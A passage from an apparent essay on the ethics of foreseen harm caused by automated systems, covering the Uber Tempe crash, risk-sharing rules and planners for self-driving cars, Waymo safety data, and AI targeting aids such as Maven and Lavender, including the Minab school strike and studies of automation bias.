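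Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary maneuvers. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph.

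The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The board does not assign legal blame. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

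Nobody at Uber intended to hit a pedestrian, and Herzberg's death did not serve any of the company's aims. But Uber delayed braking to keep the vehicle from reacting to false alarms, which left more of the danger with people in the road, and it relied on one easily bored person to intervene when needed. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available again and allowed its own to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Because these precautions were available before the crash, it is hard to argue that Uber had the proportionate reason that the doctrine of double effect requires.

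### Who should bear the risk?

Kauppinen thinks a car should take account of who created the danger. He imagines three students who are racing home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, and can avoid them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Although this would endanger one person instead of three, Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the students chose the risk and the man did not. He thinks directing the risk at the students wouldn't violate their rights, though he doesn't claim they deserve to be hurt.

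If the three are marathon runners who followed misleading signs onto an open road, they are as innocent as the man on the footpath. In that case, the driver should steer towards him.

Kauppinen applies the same principle to passengers. In one example, a freak accident sends Jerry's well-maintained car out of control. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel in a machine he knew might endanger others, so Kauppinen thinks the car should go into the ravine by default. A human driver might be entitled to save herself, but a programmer is a third party and has no such excuse for favouring Jerry.

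Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that Jerry did nothing different from every other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can clear Jerry of blame but does not make it fair to shift the harm from his journey onto Janey. Because Jerry's responsibility is small, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

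This is a good argument against programming cars to protect their passengers at any cost, but it leaves out the company that profits from the journey. The company also created the risk, but it can't be physically injured in a crash. Steering can only move the danger between Jerry and Janey, so the company has to bear its share in some other way, such as by paying compensation.

A car would have to tell reckless students from lost runners, which is difficult in practice. *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a man who walked into the path of a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph at night. The driver said it was in self-driving mode, and police said video showed the car braking and veering left before it hit him. The man might have been careless, confused or looking for help. A car can't tell which in a second or two,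 and Kauppinen himself doubts that current or near-future systems could make such judgments.

### Necessity and the German rules

Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, looks for guidance in the legal defence of necessity, which is a defence for someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. Keeling (2018) explains in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* that the aim of this approach is to agree on how to program cars without first agreeing on which moral principles are correct.

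The defence of necessity could help a programmer with months to think, because courts have sometimes treated it as a justification for a considered decision, not merely as an excuse for people who panic. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one. She would have died soon anyway, and her dependence on her sister was killing them both. Courts have been much less willing to let people kill someone merely because it would save a larger number. In 1884 an English court convicted two starving, shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a companion.

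Santoni de Sio concludes that cars may damage property to save people, but should not systematically steer into people who would otherwise have been safe. If a car can hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, it should hit the vehicle, even if the pedestrian was negligent. Kauppinen disagrees and would give weight to the pedestrian's negligence. Santoni de Sio's rule is easier to apply, because a car can detect a pedestrian far more reliably than it can detect negligence.

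In 2017, a German government commission issued 20 ethical rules for automated driving. It held that automated driving is justified only if it promises less harm than human driving, and that protecting people comes before protecting animals or property. It prohibited cars from choosing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Finally, it held that people who help create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

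Germany's 2021 statute on self-driving cars, which Hölzer (2025) summarises in *Enter Technico*, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. These requirements leave open whether a car may swerve towards one person to save five.

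United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems allow a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause another collision in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that cars should brake by default, because swerving exposes more people to consequences that the car cannot predict. This default is sensible when the car has little information, but engineers must still decide when the car brakes and how hard, which were the decisions that mattered in Tempe.

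### A planner that shares risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to each person nearby on each path. It multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on things like speed, mass and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex.

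The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then chooses the path with the lowest cost, counting delay and discomfort as well as risk. If no acceptable path exists, only risk counts. The cost of risk is

*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*D*

Each *w* is a weight that someone has to choose. The other terms are:

- *B*, the average risk per person.
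- *E*, the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- *M*, the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- *D*, a discount for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

Suppose a car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. Passing close carries a 2.4% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5. Passing wide cuts that chance to 0.6% but adds a 0.5% chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.6 to each of the passenger and the oncoming driver. In this invented example, the weights are all 1 and nobody is responsible for the danger.

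| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to passenger | 0 | 0.003 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 0.003 |
| Average risk, *B* | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Average difference, *E* | 0.008 | 0 |
| Worst harm, *M*, if γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total cost if γ = 1 | 0.512 | 0.603 |
| Worst harm, *M*, if γ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Total cost if γ = 10 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

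Passing wide has a lower total risk and shares it equally. However, the planner passes close if the exponent γ is 1, because the worst possible harm outweighs everything else, and passes wide only when γ is higher, such as 10. The cyclist's safety therefore depends on a setting that most road users will never hear about. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.01 per person would rule out passing close, whatever the value of γ. Staying behind the cyclist might be safer than either, though it would cause some delay.

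As printed, the discount for responsibility, *D*, is a total, while *B* is an average. With three people on the road and a cyclist whose responsibility is set at 0.5, the two terms together would reward the planner for increasing the cyclist's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so *D* presumably needs to be an average too.

The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the ethical planner greatly reduced the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed close to its level under the selfish planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car. However, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists from simulated crashes was about the same under the ethical and selfish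 planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility term because other road users in the simulations never reacted to the car.

### How safe are driverless cars now?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate uses police records from the cities where Waymo operates, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most. The table counts crashes regardless of fault. The first two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates and differences.

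| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The injury benchmark adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that, by one government estimate, are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. Waymo found similar reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles.

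These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same kinds of street. They are weaker evidence about deaths, which the company counts together with serious injuries. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, we would expect fewer than three over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the gap would be smaller in a comparison with careful drivers.

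The figures also don't cover freeways. Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) that Waymos had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways after similar incidents, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

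### People who would otherwise have lived

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year in a city of a million, and driverless cars would kill 20. Five of those 20 would have died anyway, but the other 15 would have lived if people had kept driving. Driverless cars would also save 95 people whom human drivers would have killed.

The doctrine of double effect can permit replacing human drivers with self-driving cars that save 95 people but kill 15 others. The 15 deaths are side effects, since they do nothing to save the 95, and 80 fewer deaths is a weighty reason to accept them. Richens and colleagues' measure of harm gives the 15 deaths extra weight because the cars leave those people worse off than human driving would have. Even so, the switch is worthwhile unless causing a death counts more than about 5.3 times (80 ÷ 15) as heavily as the net saving of a life.

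Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold that benefits to others can never justify violating someone's fundamental rights. Kauppinen points out that, on his own view of who should bear risk, this principle would keep driverless cars off the road until they could judge who had created a danger nearly as well as people can. He prefers to accept some violations if they are rare enough and the benefits are large enough, but he insists that we count them, since cars might save many lives without saving "the right lives".

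Frick's approach offers a way to justify the change to each person. If the cars lower everyone's risk of death from 100 in a million to 20 in a million, everyone has reason to welcome them beforehand, including the 15 people who will die because of them.

That justification fails for anyone whose own risk goes up. Hölzer warns that a fall in total crashes could hide a shift of danger from passengers to more vulnerable people, and notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians as a whole, but a smaller group could still be worse off. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that American regulators are examining whether a software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Most of the incidents happened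 after the update.

If self-driving cars put children getting off buses in more danger than before, telling their parents that fewer adults are dying at intersections does not justify the added risk. Albeu reports that after a Waymo passed a stopped bus while a pupil was still in the road, the Austin school district asked the company not to operate during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo could agree and still keep most of the benefit, so the lives its cars save during the rest of the day are not a reason to refuse.

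## How do military decision aids change foreseen civilian harm?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers over the same distance, but an army has no fixed number of attacks to carry out. Software that prepares targets faster lets an army attack more of them, so the total number of civilian deaths may rise even if each strike kills fewer civilians on average. For example, if a program halves the average from 0.4 deaths per strike to 0.2 and the army then strikes three times as often, it will kill 50% more civilians. The doctrine of double effect can permit this only if the extra strikes achieve enough to justify the extra deaths.

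### From intelligence to strike

American officers call the steps leading to an attack the "kill chain". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, these steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets with weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews.

Planning a strike on a fixed site, such as a naval base, can begin years before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the last day or two before an attack, reviewers recheck the targets. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a software comparison of old and new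 satellite images.

The main American decision aid for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and, among other tasks, finds targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected.

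Maven can also suggest which targets to hit first and which munitions to use. Accounts differ on how much of this involves Claude, Anthropic's language model. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

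Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed a larger speedup in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning about a thousand targets for the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days, they had about five minutes for each target.

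### How planners estimate civilian deaths

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the American method. Planners first confirm what the target is and look for civilians and protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects. If they find any, they check whether a different weapon, fuse or direction of attack would spare them. If some danger remains, they estimate the casualties, and if the estimate is high enough, a more senior officer makes the decision.

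In simplified form, the last calculation is

expected deaths = floor area at risk × people per unit of area × share of them likely to die

Suppose the flats beside the rocket store have 1,000 square metres of floor space within range. If planners assume two people per 100 square metres at night, 20 people are at risk. If a fifth of them would die, the estimate is four deaths. If only eight people are at home in the afternoon, the estimate falls to 1.6. The commander should attack in the afternoon, unless the enemy would move the rockets before then.

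The population figures usually come from tables organized by building type and time of day, not from a count of who is at home. A program could use more recent evidence, such as mobile-phone signals, but it would miss small children. The method leaves out some factors that planners can't reliably predict, including secondary explosions, faulty weapons and passers-by. It also depends on planners having identified the target correctly.

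### What a casualty limit does

Before a campaign, an army may set a number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs a superior's permission to strike. American forces have called this the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the number was 30, and commanders who expected to exceed it needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

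This kind of limit determines only who may approve a strike. If the limit is 20 deaths and an officer expects 18, he can approve the strike himself, and nobody above him will ask whether the target is worth 18 lives.

The limit also gives planners a reason to lower their estimates. Suppose the estimate for a strike is 24 deaths and the limit is 20. A planner could get below 20 by choosing a smaller bomb, or by assuming that a fifth of the residents have fled, which reduces the estimate to 19.2. The officer sees a number below the limit in both cases, but only the smaller bomb reduces the danger to residents.

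### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published ‘Lavender’ in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters.

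According to the officers, the army let officers rely on the list after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. It often bombed fighters in their homes because they were easier to find there.

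Kingsley and colleagues (2024) reported similar limits in the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. They found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. An order the next day limited the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger to 500 a day, but commanders lifted that cap two days later. A daily cap at least required someone to think about the campaign as a whole, which a limit for each strike does not.

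The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to check each target independently, and that it assessed every strike individually and did not attack when the expected civilian harm was excessive. It later acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law.

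The dispute about Lavender is partly over terminology, because a database that cross-references intelligence can also produce a rating. The more important disagreement is over what the analysts did. A directive to check each target doesn't show that they checked, and the accounts of six anonymous officers aren't enough to establish how common the 20-second approvals were. The evidence for the casualty limits is stronger because Kingsley and colleagues also reviewed military records.

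Abraham's sources described a crude way of estimating how many people were in a house. The program started with the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of people thought to have left the neighbourhood. If that share was half, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived.

An estimate of how many people remain in each house could be accurate on average and still be wrong about every house. Families tend to leave or stay together, so a house where ten people lived might now contain ten people or nobody. If half the families on a street of such houses had left, the estimate would be five people per house. An army that allowed five deaths per strike could then approve an attack on every house, although half of the attacks would kill ten people. Some houses would contain more than ten, because displaced relatives had moved in.

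Bombing fighters at home also raises a problem that a casualty limit can't solve. The families' deaths contribute nothing to killing the fighter, so on most accounts they are side effects. But if the army could have killed the same man on the road an hour later without killing his family, it failed to minimise the harm, even if the strike was within the limit. The army's best defence would be that it might not have found him again.

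### Three kinds of harm

A casualty estimate covers only some of the harm an army can expect. The table separates the deaths in the estimate from harm to people the army attacks by mistake.

| Kind of harm | What the people deciding know | Included in the estimate? | How the doctrine applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths foreseen in the estimate | Roughly how many bystanders this strike will kill | Yes | Directly, because the deaths are side effects of the strike |
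| Misidentification | Nothing about the mistake, since they think the target is military | No | Not as a side effect, because the attacker aims at the target |
| A foreseeable rate of misidentification | That some share of all the strikes will hit the wrong target, or they could work this out | No | Only to the decision to adopt the system or set its pace |

If Lavender's reported error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Planners counted them as fighters, so no estimate of civilian casualties would include them.

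Misidentification also removes the justification for killing bystanders. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on suspected junior fighters, each expected to kill 15 bystanders, and one target in ten is the wrong man. About 100 strikes would then each kill an innocent target and 15 bystanders, for a total of 1,600 deaths with no military gain. The army would have included the 1,500 bystanders in its casualty estimates, but wrongly accepted their deaths as incidental to killing fighters.

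An officer reviewing one strike sees only a 10% chance that it will achieve nothing, but whoever approved the list has to justify all 1,600 deaths and show that a better check would have been too burdensome.

An accuracy figure for the software is not enough to work out the rate of mistaken strikes. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but the other 40% can include failures such as overlooking a camouflaged tank, which harm no civilians. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because it overlooks camouflaged ones. To predict mistaken strikes, an army needs to know how often the software marks something civilian as military, and how often people then fail to notice the error.

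### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Investigators for a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Some earlier reports gave higher totals.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the American intelligence record still classified the site as military.

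One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that targeteers used. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

The officials listed several other failures. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise the list of targets. Hegseth had cut the teams that worked on reducing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

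They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven, expecting it to warn them of stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir told the newspaper that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

The children died because of a misidentification, not as a side effect of hitting something else. If the planners relied on the old record, they would have counted the people inside as military, so even a careful estimate of civilian casualties could have left out almost everyone who died.

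It was also the kind of error whose rate planners could have foreseen. Suppose one record in 500 on an old target list wrongly describes a civilian site as military. An army that attacks 1,000 sites from the list should expect to hit two such sites, and has about an 86% chance of hitting at least one. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all supported by Maven. At the same error rate, planners should expect 27 mistakes in that many strikes.

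The planners had a military reason to hurry, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. But a school stays in one place, so anyone could have corrected the record at any time after 2019 without giving up surprise. 25 people could have checked 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week if each site took an hour to compare with recent images and public websites. It is hard to see what good could have justified skipping that precaution.

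On 17 September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. The mission classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack and called the failure more than negligence, saying the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

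That finding attributes knowledge to a country, but it is less clear which person had it. The analyst who knew the site had changed may not have known it was a target, and the targeteers may not have known about the change. A commander could still have been aware of a general risk, because anyone who attacks a thousand sites in one day from an ageing list has reason to expect that some entries are wrong. Whether that is enough for recklessness about this particular school depends on which decision a court examines, as it did for the directors of the taxi fleet.

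The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions, but it was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials said that the work had been all but complete for months. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July President Trump said that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Neither the casualty estimate for the strike nor any record of what the last reviewers saw is public.

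### Were people to blame, or the software?

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who compiled the target list were at fault. According to these sources, the compilers had overlooked changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and even an internet search could have revealed the school. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought AI was not the main problem and pointed to how close the school was to a military site.

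David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

A decision aid can contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning. The outdated record would have been just as wrong on paper, but Maven helped planners turn a long list into a thousand strikes in a day. That left people less time to find the error, and some of them assumed that the program was checking for it. Replacing Maven with an older, slower program would not have corrected the record.

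The response to Minab suggests that the same technology could have helped. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that the feature has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence.

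### Why a person's approval may add little

A human check is most useful when the person's mistakes are independent of the software's. Suppose 10% of the targets a program marks are mistakes. An officer who examines the evidence separately and catches four out of five of these errors will mistakenly approve 2% of the marked targets. An officer who approves whatever the program suggests will mistakenly approve 10%.

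Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how people work with such advice in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students carried out a simulated flight task, watching gauges and responding to events. Some had a computer that usually prompted them correctly. When the computer gave no prompt, the students who had it responded correctly to about 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Both groups could see the gauges, which were accurate, so the students with the computer did worse because they were waiting for it to alert them. The officials similarly described staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

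Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to combat in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one from memory as an enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

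Participants in that experiment could rely on little besides a fading memory, so they had some reason to defer to the robot. An intelligence officer who has time can look at the images again, so the results are most relevant to hurried approvals, such as the 20-second checks that Abraham's source described.

People don't always defer to machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training could help, though a short introductory course might increase over-reliance.

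None of these experiments tested trained officers choosing real targets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says that people are prone to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them. An army could measure this tendency in its own officers by secretly adding known schools and hospitals to practice target lists and counting how many the officers approve.

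### What happened in Somalia

Maven has been in use long enough for researchers to look for its effects on civilian deaths. Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, except for deaths per strike, which can be calculated from them.

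| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

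The rules also changed at about the same time, so not all of this should be attributed to Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement that forces be nearly certain a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths from each one.

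The looser rules were also in force for about nine months of the "before" period, so the two columns don't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the same months of 2018 would be fairer, but would involve far fewer strikes. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules. Nobody outside the military can do this, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

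Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion and give good reason to doubt that better technology must already have saved civilians. But they don't show that Maven increased the risk in each strike. They fit the simpler explanation that an army with looser rules and a faster way of finding targets attacked more often.

### Could decision aids reduce the harm?

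Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he means to do. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and decades of psychological research show that bias distorts decisions, especially under danger and uncertainty. If autonomous weapons make fewer unlawful attacks than real soldiers, their lack of human understanding may be a poor reason to reject them.

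People mistake civilians for enemies without AI too. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. In Danielson and colleagues' study, participants treated an unknown person in a farmhouse as probably an enemy soldier. A program could consistently apply the legal presumption that such a person is a civilian, unaffected by fatigue.

Heller writes about weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so his argument applies only partly to decision aids. An officer who is frightened or vengeful can ignore a program's warning, or use the program to find more people to attack. A program can also repeat human mistakes in its data, as Maven did in Minab. But if the problem is human bias, a decision aid could help by warning people about errors they tend to miss.

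*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report by the American research organisation CNA, considers how armies could use AI to reduce harm to civilians. For example, a program could detect that a family has walked into the blast area since the planners made their estimate, or that a building on the target list now has a playground. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that some people see AI as a way to minimise civilian casualties, while others think it can't replace professional judgement.

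Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Albergotti compares AI in war with self-driving cars, which can have horrific accidents and still be safer overall. He also warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale because it increases the number of strikes. The comparison would be more convincing if armies published figures like Waymo's, covering the number of strikes, the civilian deaths from each, and the cases where a target turned out to be civilian.

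Even if a program makes each strike safer, an army must still decide how to use the time it saves. Suppose preparing a target used to take three hours and now takes five minutes. Staff could spend another hour checking who is in the building and still prepare nearly three times as many targets as before. Without the extra check, they could prepare 36 times as many. The software allows either pace, and a commander who chooses the faster one has to count the additional mistakes among the foreseeable consequences of that choice.

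## Do people judge a machine's side effects as they judge a person's?

Voters, jurors and legislators, few of whom have read any philosophy, judge the armies and car companies that cause foreseen harm. Philosophers often appeal to what most people think about trolley and bomber cases, and psychologists have tested some of these claims.

### Four runaway trains

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers from about 5,000 website visitors from 120 countries, though most were American. Four of the dilemmas involve a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. The table includes only each person's answer to the first dilemma they saw.

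| Act | Role of the one man's death | Share who thought it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank shoves a heavy man off a footbridge into its path | Means | 11% |
| Oscar turns the train onto a side track | Side effect | 72% |
| Ned turns the train onto a side track, where hitting the man slows it | Means | 56% |

The acceptance rates for Denise's and Frank's acts are 78 points apart, but the acts differ in several ways. Frank touches his victim, and he creates a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, and the researchers wrote their stories to differ only in whether hitting the man helps to save the five. The gap between Ned and Oscar is 16 points, so the distinction between means and side effects seems to explain only a small part of the gap between Denise and Frank, the best-known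 contrast in the literature. More than half of the participants accepted Ned's act, which resembles the looping trolley, and so sided with Thomson's intuition against McMahan's.

When the same people judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues think the nearly identical wording encouraged identical answers. People who compare the two cases may instead decide that the difference doesn't matter. The researchers later contacted people who had seen only one of the pair, and 33% of the 207 who replied permitted Oscar's act but not Ned's. They had contacted only people whose first answer fitted that pattern, so the share in the whole sample was probably lower.

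Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested more stories on 332 people, who rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In all six pairs that compared the two, participants rated harm used as a means lower than harm as a side effect, by 0.24 to 1.12 points and by about 0.46 on average. Touching the victim lowered ratings by a similar amount on average, and causing harm instead of allowing it lowered them by about 0.89.

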